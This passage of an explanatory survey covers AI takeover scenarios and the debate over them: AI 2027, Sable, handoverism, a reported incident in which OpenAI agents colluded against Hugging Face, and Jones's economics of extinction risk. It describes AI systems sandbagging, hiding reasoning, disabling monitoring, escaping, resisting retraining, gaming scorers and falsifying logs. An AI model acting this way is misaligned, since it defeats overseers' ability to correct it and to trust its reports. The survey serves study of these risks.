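Critics doubt that people would remain so passive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios assume AI's own progress continues undisturbed while it disrupts work, politics and culture. Millions of people who had lost their jobs might strike, sabotage data centres or elect governments hostile to AI, which could slow or redirect the technology. Jedlička finds that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only feedback that makes matters worse. Neither states the assumption of undisturbed progress outright, but Ishizaki and Sugiyama do in a related model of self-improving AI, which allows for no outside disruption except limited resources.

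History gives some reason to expect resistance to AI. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička adds that people act on their beliefs even when they are wrong, as when customers who mistakenly think a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. People who blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused may still turn against AI. Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", a break in society that could happen before very advanced AI exists, because people expect it to arrive.

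Countries would also react differently. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and China's government controls companies more tightly, so Jedlička doubts that disempowerment would be global and uniform.

This critique suggests that a smooth loss of human power is less likely, but it does not show that people would keep control. The Luddites lost, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. Conflict might even speed up delegation if a government facing riots handed more of its policing to AI.

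Kulveit and colleagues gave the best available reply before the critique appeared. They expect that people may notice the change and object, but that their means of resisting will have weakened. In the invented country, strikers could threaten 69% of state revenue at the start and only 7% at the end. People would have the most power when the harm was hardest to see. Countries that held back would also grow more slowly, so the strongest economies could be those where people had the least influence.

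This explains why resistance might fail if it comes late, but it leaves open whether early resistance would work. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible. They propose measuring AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation, and building AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They expect direct limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs companies, the harder they will try to get round it.

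The tax argument leaves out the influence people have through voting. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and receive large sums from the state, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them, because they vote. A whole population living on payments from AI revenue might be just as hard to ignore. But an election, like a shareholders' vote, has effect only if the officials, soldiers or AI systems that carry out decisions respect the result. A law that kept enough humans in key posts would therefore protect voters better than a generous income would.

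Owners could also tell their companies to keep managers who can overrule AI, but this would mainly protect the owners' own control and could still leave everyone else without power. Wealth is not a secure defence either when the economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was rich and powerful when the Industrial Revolution began but lost ground to entrepreneurs.

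They give no probability for gradual disempowerment, but they quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that ended in extinction, with most of that risk falling between 2030 and 2040. His estimate is a personal judgement and doesn't cover outcomes in which people survive without influence.

### Handing over control on purpose

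Some people think humanity should deliberately give AI control, a view that became known as "handoverism". The writer Ruxandra Teslo brought it to wider notice in November 2026. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. The employee did not want this outcome but preferred it to extinction, and saw no other possibility once superintelligence existed.

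Teslo distinguishes handoverism from the rarer view that AI should replace humanity. Handoverists want people to survive and live well while AI sets the direction of civilisation. Teslo understands the blogger Scott Alexander to favour a version in which people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter essay, calls this version "God" and lists it after "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman".

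One argument for a handover is that a fully aligned superintelligence would make better decisions than people do. Another is that every alternative is worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover but knows of only one better plan, which is not to build superintelligent AI. In this view, companies that reject handover while building such systems have no real plan. Mowshowitz also quotes roon, an OpenAI employee, who observes that organisations with quite different goals have all given more of themselves to the technology because those that did so succeeded. Such competition helps explain why a handover might happen, but it gives less reason to want one.

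Teslo objects that most of humanity has not consented to such a regime, that it is hard to see what democracy would mean under it, and that nobody has explained how people could establish that the AI was benevolent. The last objection is the most damaging to Alexander's version, which depends on people judging the AI correctly before they give up the power to correct a mistake. Parekh would prefer billions of AI systems working for billions of people to one or two systems in charge. Chin and colleagues give this some support, since they attribute humanity's past resilience to having many parts that fail in different ways. But billions of copies of the same model might all fail in the same way.

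The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. According to Mowshowitz, Barak accepts that this will fail on the current path and that it requires a cap on the pace of progress, but he does not know a good way to set one. Apollo Research wants AI companies to report to governments how much of their own work they have automated, so that governments can notice a handover to AI inside a company.

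It is unclear how many people support handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it, and describes the idea as extremely unpopular with the public. In late November, Axios reported that executives at rival companies were criticising a view, common inside Anthropic, that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied supporting handover. Williams doubts the denial, citing Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

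A voluntary handover would still be AI domination if people could not reverse it. If a country votes to abolish elections, its citizens are then as unable to remove their rulers as they would be after a coup, and people born later will have had no vote on the change. Sienicki and Sienicki's test for permanent disempowerment applies even if people agreed to it. Consent might still make a handover more legitimate, and a reader may think survival justifies one.

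If people could end the arrangement, it would be delegation, even on a very large scale. For example, voters might appoint an AI to govern for ten years, but their right to dismiss it would matter only if people could still govern when the term ended.

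## Scenarios in which AI seizes control

People can lose influence gradually even if no AI system wants power, but stories of AI takeover usually begin with a system that secretly does. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed. It runs month by month from the clumsy AI assistants of 2025 to human extinction in 2030, and includes a second ending in which people stay in charge. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland has one of the best records in competitive forecasting. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 people.

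### Automated research in AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its AI systems mainly to do AI research. A progress multiplier measures how much this speeds up the research. With a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as its staff would in three weeks without AI.

| Date in the story | System | Multiplier | What the system can do |
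|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Solve well-specified coding problems under close supervision |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Run experiments almost as well as the best human engineers |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Write code better than any person |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | Do most of the research; most human staff can no longer help |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Do AI research better than any person |

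In AI 2027, AI speeds up AI research despite bottlenecks. By March 2027, OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3 can do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because experiments still need computers and somebody still has to judge which ones are worth running. AI 2027 assumes that AI surpasses people at that judgement within six months. After that, only computing power limits the 300,000 copies of Agent-4.

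Chinese government spies and hackers steal Agent-2 in February 2027, and DeepCent, China's leading AI company, starts using it. By September DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain and has half as much computing power.

### A system that people trust too long

OpenBrain trains its systems to succeed at hard tasks, but it can reward honesty only where it can check the answers. Agent-3 learns to tell the staff what they want to hear but does not plot against them, whereas Agent-4 does. Agent-4's goals amount to continuing AI research, gaining knowledge and influence, and avoiding shutdown, with almost no concern for what people want. This is the misaligned branch of the probability tree, except that the bad goals cause the takeover, as in Carlsmith's calculation.

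In *AI 2027*, supervision of Agent-4 fails for several reasons. Agent-3 checks Agent-4's work but is less capable. Agent-4 reasons in "neuralese", long strings of numbers that neither people nor Agent-3 can read. It also runs the company's cybersecurity. Agent-4 has no reason to escape, because if it keeps its overseers' trust, it will get to design its own successor.

OpenBrain's safety team still finds evidence against Agent-4, though each piece could be a false alarm. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been trying to do them badly. Other tests suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and takeover.

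In October 2027, a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the press. The government responds by joining the company's leaders on an Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Research is moving at 50 times the ordinary rate, so two months of work produce about eight years of ordinary progress, and the United States could lose its lead if it pauses even briefly. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in the "race" ending and 6–4 to stop in the "slowdown" ending.

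### Who holds power in each ending

In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect and serve Agent-4. Agent-5 gives excellent advice, and by the end of 2027 powerful members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders rely on it. AI 2027 says that December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. In mid-2028 Agent-5 still asks permission for important decisions, but officials almost always agree, and it has effectively disabled the monitoring system.

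In one scenario, AI domination begins around the start of 2028. Officials keep their formal powers, and most people are delighted. Incomes rise, new medicines arrive every week, and the government provides generously for people who lose their jobs.

Agent-5 then persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and DeepCent's AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both countries hand over weapons and factories to their AI systems. In 2029 the two systems propose a peace treaty under which a joint successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 serves only the AI systems that designed it, though people believe it will serve both nations. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. AI has dominated humanity for about two and a half years by then, and Growiec and Prettner's survival function would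 stay at 1 throughout that period before dropping almost to 0.

In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts the link through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts. Researchers question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain replaces it with Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. The change sets OpenBrain back, since Safer-1 has a multiplier of only 20 and Agent-4 had reached 70. To protect the American lead, the president forces rival companies to sell OpenBrain most of their computers, which raises its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. Researchers have an aligned system, Safer-2, by January 2028 and a superintelligent one, Safer-4, by April.

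The Oversight Committee, now 10 to 20 executives and officials, then controls the most powerful technology in history. Kokotajlo and colleagues leave open whether it gives that control to Congress or keeps it for good, which would mean rule by a few people. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the team's later work, describe *AI 2027* as ending in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, which is more definite than the text.

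Human control is incomplete even in this ending. DeepCent's new system is misaligned, and in July 2028 it secretly offers Safer-4 a deal that would give DeepCent's system a minority of the resources in space. The two systems design a version of Consensus-1 that puts their treaty above any later order or attempt at retraining, and both countries install it on most of their chips. Afterwards neither government can revoke the treaty. The Americans delegated that decision knowingly, because Safer-4 told the White House the truth, but China's leaders heard a false account and did not know they had lost it. In 2030 China's AI systems help to overthrow its government.

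"AI 2027" does not recommend either course, and it describes the slowdown ending's technical assumptions as optimistic. That ending requires researchers to find, within about three months of the vote, a training method that produces the right goals. The human researchers also cannot verify for themselves that Safer-4 is safe, because AI systems wrote most of the evidence.

### Changes to the forecast

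When the scenario came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but Kokotajlo and Lifland note that the team's median estimates ranged from 2028 to 2035. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the story's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also said that adding detail makes a story less likely to be true, but that a specific story can be worth working through even if it is improbable.

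The estimates first moved later. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded to such coverage by showing that their median forecasts had shifted gradually. A month later, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with events and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. With data up to July, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

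Then the estimates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The team shortened its estimates slightly in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and by much more in November, after METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

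The forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, meaning a system that a company would choose to keep over all its human researchers. In *AI 2027* this happens in August 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

Such large swings are a reason for caution. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The team published quickly and warns of possible modelling errors. METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

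These forecasts estimate when AI will gain certain capabilities, but a takeover also depends on the AI's goals and on how people respond. The forecasters think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, so they worry more if one arrives early. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China verify each other's restraint and superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want AI companies to be open about everything except the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) so that outsiders can check the companies' work.

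### A takeover by one escaped system

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a different scenario in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A fictional company called Galvanic runs a new AI system, Sable, on a huge number of chips overnight. Sable reasons in a form that people cannot read, and it works out how to keep its own goals through further training. It later copies itself outside the company, obtains money, and recruits people, many of whom do not know whom they are working for.

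Sable has no army and at first needs human workers. It releases an engineered virus that causes cancer, and the survivors come to depend on AI for treatment and on robots for labour. Eventually it becomes far more intelligent, and its industry makes the Earth uninhabitable.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a game against a much stronger chess player, where one can confidently predict the loser without predicting the moves. They do not offer this scenario as a forecast of particular events. If they are right, objecting to the virus or the theft of money does not refute their conclusion. But the comparison depends on two assumptions that need evidence: that the AI is already much stronger than people in the abilities that matter, and that people cannot stop it before it wins.

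### Two policy exercises

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, published *The future of AI*, which describes five scenarios with two endings each. The main variables are whether AI quickly automates AI research and whether one actor or many control the most advanced systems. CFG began with 25 possible variables and finished the work in April 2025, the month *AI 2027* appeared.

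In CFG's "Plateau", progress levels off by late 2026 and companies turn to cheaper, narrower products. In one ending, people adapt during a calm period. In the other, somebody removes the safeguards from a powerful model that anyone can download, and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. Governments respond by banning open publication of the largest models and expanding their cyber defences. METR estimated that by November 2026 progress at Anthropic had reached about twice its old pace, which is strong evidence against the plateau. In "Big AI", a few companies control the technology, and in one ending even governments cannot challenge them, so the technology's owners would rule. CFG also warns that humanity risks losing control of powerful systems if safeguards do not keep up.

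*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, describes eight possible futures and is mainly about which countries gain power. According to a summary by geopolitic.ro (2025), in "The New '90s" centralised development strengthens the United States, while in "Cold War 2" decentralised development strengthens its rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", an AI system malfunctions on a large scale and the world stops developing artificial general intelligence. This disaster is clear and happens early enough for people to act on it, whereas the only warnings in the race ending of *AI 2027* are ambiguous.

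| Scenario | Speed | Number of AI systems | Physical force | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Nine months from automated coding to superintelligence | Two rivals, then one joint successor | Governments hand over weapons and factories | Leaders see warnings and carry on |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Thirteen months | Two rivals, then one system that enforces their treaty | Robot armies, with the committee in overall control | Leaders shut down the suspect system |
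| Yudkowsky and Soares | A sudden jump, then a slower rise | One, in many copies | None at first, then a virus and robots | Nobody recognises the danger in time |
| CFG's "Plateau" | Progress levels off by late 2026 | Many, mostly narrow | None under AI control | In one ending, governments restrict publication |
| RAND's "The Corked Bottle" | Fast enough for a large malfunction before development stops | Several developers | A malfunction does the damage, without a war | The world stops development |

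RAND has also tested how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants played the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a crisis. RAND designs each exercise in this series around an acute threat to American security or the economy. The format therefore assumes that leaders know they face an emergency and can still act, whereas in *AI 2027* Agent-5 prevents any such meeting.

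### What a takeover requires

The takeover scenarios assume that an AI has goals people did not intend and have not recognised, that it is far more capable than people, that laboratories and armed forces depend on AI, and that nobody corrects the problem in time.

An AI that seizes control needs a motive, and it has to hide that motive while people can still stop it. In *AI 2027*, people could probably switch off Agent-5 as late as December 2027, so it does not attempt a coup then. Reasoning in neuralese, which people cannot read, is only one way to hide. *AI 2027* suggests that companies might instead train models to make their written reasoning look good, so that the models learn to communicate in messages that seem harmless. But it concedes that if AI systems still reason in mostly honest English when they automate research, misalignment will be much easier to notice.

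The AI also needs a large lead over people in research and engineering, though not necessarily over other AI systems. In AI 2027, DeepCent's AI is weaker than Agent-5, and the two make a deal instead of fighting. The AI does not have to be a brilliant manipulator either. AI 2027 states that its story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than an ordinary corporate lobbyist.

The two AIs depend on people in different ways. Agent-4 needs OpenBrain to let it build its successor, while Sable escapes and works from outside, without an army. But any AI that intends to outlive humanity needs machines that can run power stations and repair chips. If it killed everyone before it had them, it would soon lose its electricity. Both stories therefore include a long period in which the AI needs people, who could regain control during that time if they understood what was happening.

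All the takeover stories require that people miss this chance. *AI 2027* attributes the failure to competition. With a lead of two years instead of two months, the committee could have paused without losing much. The story therefore needs a close rivalry or another reason for haste, but it doesn't specifically need China to steal Agent-2. The dates could also change, although a slower rise in capabilities would give people more time to investigate.

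### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack.

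The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how an automated program scored their work, so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Some risked their own scores to collect information for the group, and some joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their task. They also experimented with falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small falsifications.

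The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to analyse the material with AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not see every message, and their remit did not cover events after 13 July.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, thinks the attack was a major warning. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares it with cheating by single agents six months earlier and writes that it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The figure describes how far she thinks AI behaviour has moved, not the probability of a takeover. She thinks that within six months AI agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company.

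In her account, such a group could recruit newer, more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more work to AI, the group could gain control of the company and the next generation of AI. Governments and armed forces might depend on that AI by then, which would let the group seize military power. Her scenario closely resembles the race ending of *AI 2027*.

The incident supports the early part of this account better than the later part. It showed that agents can cooperate on a large scale against their developer's wishes and try to conceal what they are doing, but they did this to get better scores, so it did not show them seeking lasting power. Cotra replies that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program and could easily have been more secretive if they had been trying to fool people.

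In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, points out that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its commercial products would have. He considers the incident an upper bound on what would happen in ordinary use. Those safeguards are a good reason to doubt that customers' agents would get as far, but they are less reassuring about agents inside AI companies, where this attack began and where Cotra expects a takeover to start.

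### Could AI seize military power?

In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Jake Steckler (2026) doubts the last step in Cotra's account. He once commanded an American military company with about $400 million of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

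Steckler describes three ways AI might overcome armed forces. It could take control of existing weapons, build its own, or use persuasion or threats to get leaders to order their troops not to fight. He thinks the first is especially difficult in the United States. The country has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of its equipment, which is generally not connected to the internet. Even today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots, use narrow AI and need crews to launch them.

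Armed forces also change slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any single obstacle, but argues that it would have to overcome too many. He expects the world to become more alert to AI risks in the meantime.

This is a strong objection to a sudden seizure of existing weapons, but *AI 2027* relies mostly on new ones. In the race ending, both governments ask their AI systems to design weapons and waive the usual rules for new factories. By the end of 2028 those factories make a million robots a month, about the rate at which American factories build cars today. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to the Second World War, when car factories switched to planes and tanks. Some cavalry units still had horses in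 that war, so a country can transform its factories faster than its army. Even so, the robots in the story are new designs, and reaching that output within a year of superintelligence is one of the scenario's boldest assumptions.

Steckler's argument that unlikely steps compound is right for any single route, but an AI might have several. If each of three independent routes had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work would be about 14%. But the routes are not independent, because an AI without hostile goals would try none of them, and an army that limited its use of AI would obstruct more than one.

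People could use an army that does not depend on AI to take back control, but only if someone realises they have lost it and orders the army to act. Agent-5 prevents this by becoming the most trusted adviser of the people who give the orders. Steckler and Cotra therefore disagree mainly about whether armed forces will come to depend on general-purpose AI before people discover that it is misaligned. Steckler thinks people will become more careful over time, but Cotra fears that later groups of agents will hide better and that companies will conceal problems, so there may be no second warning as clear as this one.

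Steckler also thinks that talk of takeover could make military officials dismiss real dangers from poorly controlled AI. He would focus on smaller and more immediate threats, partly because many measures against them would also make a takeover harder.

### How severe is a loss of control?

Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook*, published in November 2025, compares small incidents with imagined catastrophes by sorting them according to economic damage. Its three grades are deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control, which includes human extinction. Stix and colleagues count an event as a deviation if its damage falls below the economic threshold that American agencies use for national-level emergencies. They treat the boundaries between grades as approximate.

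They also question whether a catastrophe requires hidden goals. They describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and authority that misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control. They think society will probably reach this state unless it manages the pressure to use AI in critical roles, and that it would then be very unlikely to avoid a serious threat forever. In this view, dependence on AI is dangerous even if every system has good goals, although a malfunction that wrecks a power grid would not put AI in control.

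On this scale, the Hugging Face break-in would probably count as a deviation unless its costs turned out to be very large. The race ending of *AI 2027* would count as strict loss of control once Consensus-1 releases its weapons in 2030. But in that story people lose control about two years earlier, during an economic boom, when a chart based on economic damage would show nothing wrong.

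## Weighing faster growth against the risk of takeover

The committee in *AI 2027* has to decide whether a powerful AI system is worth the danger of keeping it running. Economists have studied a simplified version of that decision by asking how high a risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth. The answer depends heavily on θ, the measure of risk aversion. It is the same whether people or AI systems end up in charge, because these calculations assign no value to control.

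### A one-in-three chance of extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes the economy grow 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. After 40 years, people would be about 55 times as rich. American income per person only doubled in the past 40 years, according to the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research's 2024 article *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* But a yearly risk of 1% adds up to a 33% chance of extinction over 40 years.

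Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how long a society should run such an AI. The society chooses the number of years, T, that maximises expected satisfaction:

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

Here δ is the yearly risk, so e^(−δT) is the chance that humanity survives T years. Today's consumption is c₀, g is the growth rate, and u is the satisfaction from consumption, with death counted as zero. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once.

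One more year of AI adds 10% to consumption and brings a 1% chance of losing everything. Running the AI for another year is therefore worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten years' consumption. Jones starts from six years' consumption, because a typical American estimate values a year of life at about $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000 a year. Life becomes more valuable as people grow richer, and θ determines how much richer they must be before a year of life is worth ten years' consumption.

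| θ | Years of AI | Consumption afterwards, compared with today | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

When θ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Consumption has to rise 55-fold before people have so much to lose that further growth isn't worth the risk. When θ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so satisfaction has a ceiling. With Jones's numbers, the average American has reached six-sevenths of it. Even infinite wealth would add only the last seventh, which does not justify much risk of losing the rest.

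People with log utility do best to stop at a risk of one in three, but by Jones's formula they would accept up to about 61% if the only alternative were having no AI at all.

The result is sensitive to the assumed risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, another year of AI is worthwhile only while a year of life is worth less than five years' consumption. It is already worth six, so even people with log utility should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, and nobody knows the real risk well enough to distinguish 1% from 2%.

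People would also disagree about the gamble because their circumstances differ. An extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor person, so people in poor countries might accept more risk than Americans. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs who design AI may also be unusually willing to gamble. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or company heads to make the decision for everyone, perhaps under pressure from rivals. Humanity could then behave as if it had a low θ even if most people's θ was well above 1.

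### What longer lives change

An AI that made the economy grow 10% a year might also cure cancer and heart disease. In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly risk with a single chance of extinction when AI arrives. Without AI, the economy grows 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth taking.

| θ | 10% growth | 10% growth and life expectancy of 200 | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and life expectancy of 200 |
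|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people with θ at 2, doubling life expectancy is worth far more than making consumption infinite, because extra consumption loses value as it accumulates, while an extra year of life at a given living standard is worth about as much as the previous one. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the death rate. If every year of life brings 1 unit of satisfaction, the future is worth 1/0.02, or 50 units, when the death rate is 1%, and 1/0.015, or about 67 units, when it is 0.5%. A person could take a 25% risk of losing the 67 units and still expect 50. Faster growth accounts for the rest of the 29%.

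Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people become more patient, because extinction would destroy a future that they value more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in Jones's example. In that example, longer lives also make the population grow faster, because Jones holds the birth rate constant. But even if the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, a planner who adds up everyone's satisfaction would accept a risk of up to 50%.

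Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse. Including that view in the model would lower the limits on acceptable risk.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive will eventually die without it. He finds that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. If only expected years matter, someone with 40 years left, who would have 400 if superintelligence went well, gains from any gamble with less than a 90% chance of immediate death. Unlike a surgical patient, however, a person who preferred 40 safe years could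 not refuse the gamble.

Longer lives are a reason to want advanced AI, but a reason to accept AI domination only if people cannot get them any other way. If AI under human control could find the same cures a few years later, people could get most of the health benefit without a takeover. Jones's models compare AI with no AI, so they do not distinguish AI under human control from AI that takes over.

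### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates how much it would be worth paying to make advanced AI safer, assuming it is coming anyway. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

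Being willing to pay that much does not make the spending worthwhile, because safety work might fail. Jones's main example starts with a 1% risk of extinction within ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk to 0.67%. If the initial risk is 0.5%, the best policy is to spend 8.3% of GDP a year.

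These numbers are large even though Jones leaves out future generations. If people also value a future population as large as today's, the optimal figure in the main example rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but zero in about a third of them. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar of safety spending in the main example brings about three dollars of benefit. If spending were five times less effective, that dollar would bring only 60 cents, and it would be better to spend nothing. The case for a large safety budget therefore depends on evidence that the spending would work, and such evidence is harder to find than evidence of how much people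 value their lives.

In lecture slides from October 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones is more modest, saying that spending a third of 1% of American GDP, or about $100 billion, is easy to justify. He suggests taxing AI chips to pay for safety research, since AI companies do not bear most of the risk they create.

In this model, safety spending reduces the chance of extinction. A research programme that eliminated the risk of extinction under AI rule would therefore count as a complete success, even if people could never overrule the AI again.

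### The risk that a benevolent planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner consider a choice closer to AI domination, in which an imaginary planner who wants the best for humanity can keep people in charge, with the economy growing 1.75% a year, or accept an AI takeover that raises growth to 30%. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, everyone dies at once. Their p3 is the highest probability of misalignment at which the takeover is still worth the risk.

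Satisfaction in their model is:

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ)

C is consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, so satisfaction is zero both at subsistence and after death. When θ is above 1, satisfaction cannot exceed 1/(θ − 1).

Let C₀ be consumption today, and let a stand for C₀^(1−θ), which measures how far today's satisfaction is below the ceiling. Adding up satisfaction over all future years, discounted at a rate ρ, gives the welfare of a world in which people stay in charge:

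W₀ = [1/ρ − a/(ρ + (θ − 1)g)] / (θ − 1)

The welfare of a successful takeover, W_A, has the same formula with the faster growth rate, g_AI, in place of g. A takeover succeeds with probability 1 − p3 and is otherwise worth nothing, so the planner is indifferent when (1 − p3)W_A equals W₀. Solving for p3 gives:

p3 = a[1/(ρ + (θ − 1)g) − 1/(ρ + (θ − 1)g_AI)] / [1/ρ − a/(ρ + (θ − 1)g_AI)]

With a discount rate of 3%, the planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction if θ is 1 (a case that uses a different form of the formula). If θ is 1.5, which Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. One passage in their paper mistakenly gives this as 0.0028%, but their table lists it as a probability of 0.0028, which equals the 0.28% used in their later discussion.

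The limit is so low that almost nobody in the debate could accept the gamble. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, puts p(doom) below 0.01%, but even in Growiec and Prettner's illustration of his view, there is a 1% chance that the AI is misaligned if a takeover happens. His overall figure is lower because the illustration makes a takeover very unlikely.

### Why the limit is so low

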